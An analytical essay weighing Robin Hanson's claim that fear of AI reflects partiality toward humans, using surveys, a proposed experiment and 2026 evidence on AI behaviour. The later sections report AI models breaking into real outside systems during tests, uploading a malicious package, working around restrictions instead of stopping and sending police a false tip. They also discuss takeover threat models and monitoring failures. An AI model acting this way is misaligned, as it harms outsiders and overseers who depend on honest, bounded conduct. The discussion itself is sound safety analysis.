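A woman with no special attachment to humans could come to hold most of the views on Hanson's list because of one belief about danger. Suppose she reads Yudkowsky and Soares and accepts that training is a poor guide to what an AI will want. She will expect AIs to be stranger, more deceptive and quicker to change than Hanson does, and she will want tighter control over them. If she wonders why humans haven't destroyed one another, she may decide that they care about each other in a way that AIs won't.

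A commenter on the synthesis proposed that another common cause is how people picture AI. Hanson imagines AIs as beings with their own values, whereas many of his opponents imagine a mindless process that optimizes something. The commenter's example was a future of automated factories building self-driving Teslas with no people left. Anyone who pictures AI like that will naturally give its "experiences" little moral weight.

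People may also adopt a whole set of opinions from the camp they join. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes a growing "us and them" conflict among humans, based on identity, between those who worry about AI's present social effects and those who worry about powerful future systems. The conflict became visible after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, which over 30,000 people signed.

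A little statistics shows why the correlations can't settle the matter. In a one-factor model, each person has a hidden score f, and her answer to question j is

x_j = λ_j f + e_j

where λ_j (the "loading") is how strongly the factor affects that answer, and e_j is everything else that affects it. If the answers and f are on a standard scale and the e terms are unrelated to f and to one another, the correlation between two answers is the product of their loadings. With loadings of 0.8 and 0.5, for example, it is 0.4. Nothing in this calculation depends on what f is. It could be partiality, belief in danger, or hours spent reading AI-risk writers, and the correlations would be identical.

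Carlsmith observes that Yudkowsky and others like him, who are among the people most afraid of AI, are happy to care about AIs' welfare. If partiality were the main factor in fear of AI, they should be among those who care least. The correlation between fear and lack of concern may hold better among the public, since Carlsmith also fears that humanity as a whole will get the treatment of digital minds "horribly wrong".

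Hanson grants that seeing differences can lead to othering and that othering can lead people to see differences. An experiment could separate these possibilities better than conversations can. Researchers could randomly assign 2,000 people to read one of four descriptions of a powerful group living in 2150. The group would be either human descendants or AIs, with a stated chance of violently seizing other people's property of either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 5. Readers would then rate how strictly they would control the group, from 0 to 100. The averages below are invented.

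| Group described | Stated danger | If only danger matters | If only partiality matters | If both matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human descendants | Low | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Human descendants | High | 70 | 20 | 60 |
| AIs | Low | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| AIs | High | 70 | 60 | 80 |

The useful comparison is between humans and AIs with the same stated danger. Partiality has no visible effect if readers on average want both controlled equally strictly, but Hanson's claim gains support if they want much stricter control for AIs. In the last column, readers want AIs controlled more strictly by 20 points.

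But readers might not believe what the researchers tell them. Someone told that AIs pose a 1-in-1,000 risk may think it is 1 in 20, which would create a gap without any partiality. The researchers should therefore also ask readers for their own estimates of the danger. Partiality may have raised those estimates, though, so a second experiment would have to vary how much the AIs seem like "us" while keeping their record of behaviour the same. In *Fertile Factions*, Hanson imagines AIs joining our hobbies and fandoms, which suggests a way to do this. If people think an AI less likely to kill them after learning that it supports their football team, partiality is affecting their judgment of risk. Telling them that it shares their morals would be a weaker test, because shared morals are a real reason to feel safer.

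### Larger surveys

In a YouGov survey of 20,810 American adults cited in the synthesis, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race, and 69% appeared to support a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. Responses did not differ meaningfully by region, gender or political party, though younger people seemed more concerned.

These results don't fit well with a general fear of strangers or of change. Republicans and Democrats disagree sharply about immigration, so if the same wariness of outsiders caused both attitudes, we would expect a party difference on AI. If fear of AI were mainly a dislike of change, it would be odd for young people to feel it more, though they do have longer to live with the consequences. Hanson could reply that partiality toward humans is separate from other kinds of partiality and that nearly everyone has it, but a partiality that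 nearly everyone has would explain less of the variation in opinion.

Later polls measure something slightly different. In the spring, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults how they felt about advances in AI and let them choose several words. Among them, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". A person may be concerned about AI because of schools or electricity bills, so the 47% may not reflect the same worry as the 46% in 2023. Neither survey asked people to compare AIs with human descendants.

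Clearer Thinking, an organization that studies reasoning and decisions, asked people about 16 concerns. When participants rated their concern about AI's effects on their own lives, 36% chose one of the two lowest options and 35% chose one of the two highest. They were more worried about society than about themselves. We'd expect this if people were thinking as members of a group, but someone with a secure job might give the same answers out of sympathy for others. Clearer Thinking also asked whether it makes sense to give each person a single "overall" level of concern, a doubt that makes any one-factor explanation harder to defend.

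Hanson's claim has better support in people's open-ended survey answers. The researcher Eileen Yam told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that a notable share of these answers mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In Quillette, Hanson had suggested that long speculation about war with robots contributes to prejudice against AIs, and that fears "expand to fill the vacuum" left by ignorance. Yam's finding suggests that films fill part of that vacuum. But machines kill people in both films, so viewers may learn to exaggerate the danger rather than to be loyal to humans.

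In the tournament that prompted Hanson's conversations, the median AI expert gave a 3.9% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, one in which fewer than 5,000 humans survive. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about a tenth as much. If unfamiliarity made people fear AIs, we would expect people who work with them to fear them less. An article that Hanson quotes suggests that people who think AI is very important are more likely to become AI experts. This would explain the gap but wouldn't show which group is right.

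A commenter offered a simpler explanation than othering for why the gap persisted after long discussion. Nuclear weapons, bioterrorism and carbon dioxide, the commenter argued, come with history or measurements that can force people to change their minds, while extinction by AI has no comparable record. Another reader asked which side had moved on the other topics. If the superforecasters had moved toward the experts on those topics but not on AI, that would suggest something different than if the experts had moved toward the superforecasters.

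Experiments on how people judge AI's work come closer to measuring partiality directly. *There is bias in AI* (Mulford, 2024) describes one by Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline of MIT, who studied how knowing whether a human or an AI wrote a text affects how good and persuasive people find it. People favoured content they believed humans had written. This is partiality in Hanson's sense, but people can prefer human writing without fearing that AIs will kill them.

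### Explaining a belief by bias

Even good evidence of partiality wouldn't show that the fear of AI is mistaken, and Hanson himself has warned about arguments that attribute opponents' views to bias. In a January 2007 post quoted on the economics site Econlib, he wrote that each side in a controversy needs a theory of why the other is biased, because observers might otherwise wonder why they should take a side. He added that "we are not critical enough about these bias theories". Hanson's *In bias, meta is max* (2008) cited a review in *Science* on how knowing about biases makes people more likely to blame disagreement on everyone's biases but their own.

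Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers*, gives the example of the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who disagreed with his colleague Robert Nozick about politics. Putnam thought a "complex of emotions and judgments" stopped Nozick from seeing clearly, and he kept his own views partly for that reason. Ballantyne describes a general pattern in which people attribute a bias to someone and then give that person's testimony less weight. This can be reasonable when testimony is all we have. If an AI-risk writer offers only a gut feeling that the chance of doom is 90%, it matters whether partiality toward humans shaped that feeling. But if he gives an argument about how training works, we can check it regardless of how he feels about humans.

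Hanson's synthesis quotes the view that a moral intuition is suspect if it reflects a hidden bias toward oneself or one's own group. That is a good reason to doubt a feeling that an AI's happiness matters less than ours. It has little bearing on whether AIs will try to seize power, because that is a prediction rather than a moral intuition.

Scott Alexander's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) explains why such accusations rarely help. Almost anyone has characteristics that could bias them in either direction, and it is easy to invent a bias to fit the argument. People also notice biases against their own side much more than biases for it. The side with more at stake isn't always less trustworthy. Alexander imagines King Edward and a Jew debating whether to expel the Jews from England. The Jew has far more to lose, but it would be perverse to discount his opinion for that reason. Humans who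 object to an AI takeover are in a similar position.

Alexander accepts that pointing out a bias is fair if it gives people surprising information, if someone can quantify the bias, or if there is a less biased source to turn to. Hanson's claim may meet the first condition, since few people think of loyalty to humanity as a bias. Hanson hasn't quantified the bias. A less biased source is hard to find, because everyone in the debate is human and an AI would have its own stake in the answer.

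Alexander thinks it is most valuable for people to look for their own biases. Hanson does this when he mentions autism, but his opponents could suggest other biases he might have. By 2023, Hanson had been arguing against foom for about fifteen years and had written a book about a future in which brain emulations do most of the work.

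## How AI systems have behaved, compared with what Hanson expected

The middle step of Carlsmith's reconstruction is that AIs are no more dangerous than future humans. If they are more dangerous, fearing them more isn't arbitrary. Nobody can observe the AIs or humans of the next century, but we can compare current AIs with several predictions Hanson made in 2023 about how they would behave.

He thought the likeliest future was "lawful capitalism, with mostly gradual (albeit rapid) change overall". In his two Quillette essays and in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he expected that:

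- companies would build AIs to think and act roughly like humans, so that they fit into jobs shaped for humans;
- makers and customers would roughly choose AIs' values, test for misbehaviour and pay for most of the failures;
- law and competition would keep AIs peaceful, whether or not they felt any goodwill towards us;
- progress would come in many small steps, with AIs still "at least decades" from replacing humans on most job tasks;
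- AIs would not act as one bloc.

The worst failures Hanson foresaw would resemble military coups, or managers stealing from a firm's owners. Such failures harm the people involved but usually don't threaten the rest of the world.

### Would AIs built for human jobs share human values?

Carlsmith thought Hanson was too quick to infer that AIs will have values like ours from the claim that companies will train them to fit into the human economy. A job limits what someone does at work but shows little about what he would do with unlimited power. For example, an accountant can keep accurate books for thirty years while hating his employer.

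Hanson grants that AIs are "roughly" rather than "exactly" human. He says they may act weirdly in unusual situations and deceive people when they can get away with it. But he thinks humans do the same, and that we already handle it by testing people in unusual situations and watching them more closely when circumstances change fast.

*Problems with Robin Hanson's Quillette Article On AI* (2023), a LessWrong post, objects to how Hanson described the opposing view. He had written that AI-risk writers rely on the mere logical possibility of a huge, sudden breakthrough combined with a suddenly murderous inclination. The post argues that neither has to be sudden. On this account, an AI would have different values from the start, because nobody knows how to give it ours. While it is weak, working with us is the best way to get what it wants. Once it is capable enough, overpowering us becomes the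 better way, even if it is only slightly more capable than the AI before it and its values have not changed.

This argument is better than the one Hanson attacked, but it depends on several claims all being true. A commenter on the post listed four: AIs will have values of their own, those values will differ from ours, nobody will be able to detect or correct the difference, and most such differences are highly dangerous.

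Like Carlsmith, the post's author denies that choosing which kind of mind to create is mind control. But the author would not use a machine that made children share their parents' values exactly, because it would take away the children's freedom to change their minds. So we can want an AI to think murder is wrong and still let it disagree with us about a great deal.

The post cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which at launch plainly did not behave as Microsoft wanted, as evidence that makers lack control. By 2026, experiments on Claude, the AI company Anthropic's family of models, provided better evidence about how much control makers have. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which cut the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well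 also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

These results favour Hanson. The models applied what they learned from giving advice and reading stories to quite different situations, much as he expects AIs to absorb human culture. But Kutasov and colleagues also found that training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. This poses a difficulty for his account of testing, because a company that finds a fault and trains against similar cases may raise the test score and improve little else.

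Jack Lindsey, of the Anthropic team that studies what goes on inside models, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. So makers do influence an AI's values, as Hanson said they would, but "roughly chosen" overstates how reliably they can do it.

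### Testing, and who pays for failures

In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said people would see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late. In *AI risk, again* (2023), he predicted that the shift to an AI-dominated economy would take roughly a decade, which he thought was plenty of time for standard software testing to reveal alignment problems.

Liron Shapira, who shares Yudkowsky's view of the danger, answered Hanson in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023). Shapira argued that a superintelligent AI could build its own productive economy from scratch and would have little trouble coordinating its parts. Hanson replied in the comments that this assumes the foom, the AI's rapid self-improvement to superintelligence, has already happened. He argued that superintelligence can't explain why the AI's owners failed to notice while it was still becoming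 superintelligent.

This is one of Hanson's best points, but another commenter gave an explanation that doesn't require a superintelligence. The commenter said that developers had no good measure of which abilities are dangerous, and that their training setups would not halt a run when such abilities appeared. Even if a run did halt, managers might look at the model, see nothing wrong and resume training. The commenter added that ordinary software is full of bugs even though it is much easier to inspect than an AI model.

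Events in 2026 gave both sides some evidence. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

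A human security consultant could do something similar if her manager hired her to attack a practice network but gave her a real company's address by mistake. We would blame the manager first, but we would expect the consultant to stop once she saw real customers' names, partly because she would care about them and partly because she could go to prison. Hanson relies mostly on the fear of punishment, and it isn't clear that anything comparable restrained the models.

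The break-ins also complicate his claim that makers and customers bear the harm from most failures, because the owners of the outside systems were not testing Claude. Hanson allowed for this in Quillette, where he said the law should plausibly extend liability to failures that hurt outsiders more than the organizations responsible. The break-ins are a good reason to extend liability in this way.

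In October, Anthropic reported more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reported that in July one model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

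Hanson was right that warning signs would appear while the damage was still small, and that a company would respond to them. He was too confident about monitoring. The break-ins happened during tests, which he counts on to prevent such harm, and an AI sent a false tip to the police that no one noticed for two months.

Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that an AI shares our values if an AI waiting for a chance to seize power would pass almost as often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first kind of AI passes 99% of tests and the second, which occasionally slips up, passes 98%. Each pass multiplies the odds that we have the first kind by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01, so a hundred passes in a row wouldn't quite triple them. On harder tests that the first kind still passed 99% of the time but the second passed only 80% of the time, ten passes in a row would raise the odds more than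 eightfold. Hanson's advice to test especially for deception is therefore sound, but it gets harder to follow as AIs get better at recognizing tests.

The break-ins look more like recklessness in a very able worker than the work of an AI waiting for its chance, since such an AI would have avoided attention. The economist Daron Acemoglu has suggested a similar diagnosis. In posts collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he argued that AI companies may be creating "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence, and linked to his own article connecting AI security breaches with training. He thinks it obvious that current models do things that conflict with human objectives, but he also asks whose objectives those are. It is fair to ask Hanson the same question, because the values that suit AI companies and their customers may not suit everyone else.

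We can't tell from this how AIs compare with people. We know of four break-ins but not how often they happen, and human employees also break into computers, lie to the police and ignore restrictions. The behavior of today's models, good or bad, is also weak evidence about how far more capable ones will behave. And the incidents of 2026 can't have caused the fear that Hanson set out to explain in 2023. They give people a reason to fear AI, but someone who already feared it out of loyalty to humans may just welcome the added justification.

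### Law, competition and the question of blocs

Hanson compares AIs with large organizations, which he regards as already superintelligent in effect. He thinks these organizations are hard to control, but that competition keeps them tolerable. He expects the same of ventures run by AIs. Some would suffer the equivalent of a coup, but humans as a whole would do fine if each venture were only a small part of the economy. Shapira answered that AIs will be much more intelligent than any organization, so we can learn very little about them from our experience with companies.

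Carlsmith's more precise objection is that Hanson too readily assumes laws against killing or violently disempowering humans will still bind AIs once AIs hold most of the hard power. Hanson's own example of working adults who could rob retirees shows the difficulty. Workers expect to retire one day, so they have a selfish reason to keep the rules that protect retirees. AIs lack that reason because they will never become human.

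Hanson reasonably replies that an AI will itself become obsolete when better AIs arrive, so it may want a rule that protects the property of obsolete minds. But AIs could agree on such a rule for themselves and exclude humans, as settlers often respected one another's land titles while taking the land of the people who already lived there. Some groups of foragers survived the spread of farming, but mostly in places that farmers couldn't easily reach or didn't want.

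The commenter on Carlsmith's essay who compared AIs to clever people makes an important point in Hanson's favour, because AIs as a group could leave humans out only if they acted together. Many stories of AI takeover treat all AIs as a single agent. If AIs have diverse interests, future conflicts over power will probably not divide humans from AIs, and each side may include both. Hanson adds that better coordination technology will not greatly favour AIs over humans.

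The behavior of AI systems in 2026 fits this picture better than it fits a united revolt. A model that recklessly finishes the task its testers set is not serving the interests of AIs in general. But the comparison with clever people is weak in one respect, because a company can run many copies of one model, and those copies have far more in common than any two clever people do. If the copies share a flaw, they may all act on it at once without agreeing to.

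### How fast AI has progressed

Hanson has been much less successful at forecasting the pace of AI. Bergal (2019), one of the AI Impacts researchers who interviewed him, reported that Hanson thought human-level AI was a century away, perhaps several. She suspected that this explained a lot of his disagreement with people who worry about AI risk. If so, beliefs about timing, rather than partiality, might explain why some people fear AI and others don't.

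In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, from the GPT-3 era, Hanson gave a median date of about 2150 for human-level AI and was "pretty sure" it would not arrive within thirty years. He wrote that impressive demonstrations had appeared every decade since 1950, and that he had left graduate school in 1983 because of one. He preferred to track how much the economy pays for AI compared with human workers, a share that had long been very low and was rising very slowly.

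In August 2023, Hanson wrote in Quillette that AIs were at least decades from replacing humans on most job tasks. The *Remote Labor Index* tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and counts how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. Although freelance projects done on a computer are only part of the world's work, and the index measures quality rather than income, which Hanson would look at, this rise makes his forecast look very unlikely.

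Progress can be faster than Hanson forecast and still be gradual in his sense, meaning that no single AI leaps past everyone else. In November 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Foom would work through the same mechanism, with AI speeding up the development of better AI. But a doubled pace is far from an explosion, and outsiders noticed it, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

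Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. However, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

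Economists call those human contributions weak links. If a project has ten steps of an hour each and AI does nine of them instantly, the project still takes an hour. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of an article on AI and the economy, Jones (2026) argues that such links will slow AI's effects, perhaps for decades. American income per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, and Jones thinks growth could exceed 5% if AI eventually automates nearly everything. The economist Anton Korinek expects faster change. He warns that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years, Cole (2026) reports in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*.

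Hanson agrees with Jones about the delay and with Korinek about the explosion. He expects the economy to double every few months once factories run by human-level AIs can make everything they need, including more AIs.

Hanson reached a similar rate by extrapolating from the earlier speed-ups in growth. Shapira asked what justifies the method. He argued that to predict whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill everyone on Earth, we would work out what the bomb does rather than use economic history. Hanson answered that Shapira offered no other basis for estimating rates and appealed only to uncertainty. That was a reasonable answer in March 2023, but by late 2026 METR and others were measuring the pace of AI progress directly.

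In *AI risk, again*, Hanson argued that people in 1500 could have done little to prepare for controlling the organizations and weapons of the twentieth century, and that we should likewise mostly save our resources until we know more about the AIs we will have to control. That advice made sense for someone who expected to wait until 2150. It is much weaker now that AI systems can do two-fifths of the freelance projects in a test as well as professionals, and have already broken into real computers by mistake.
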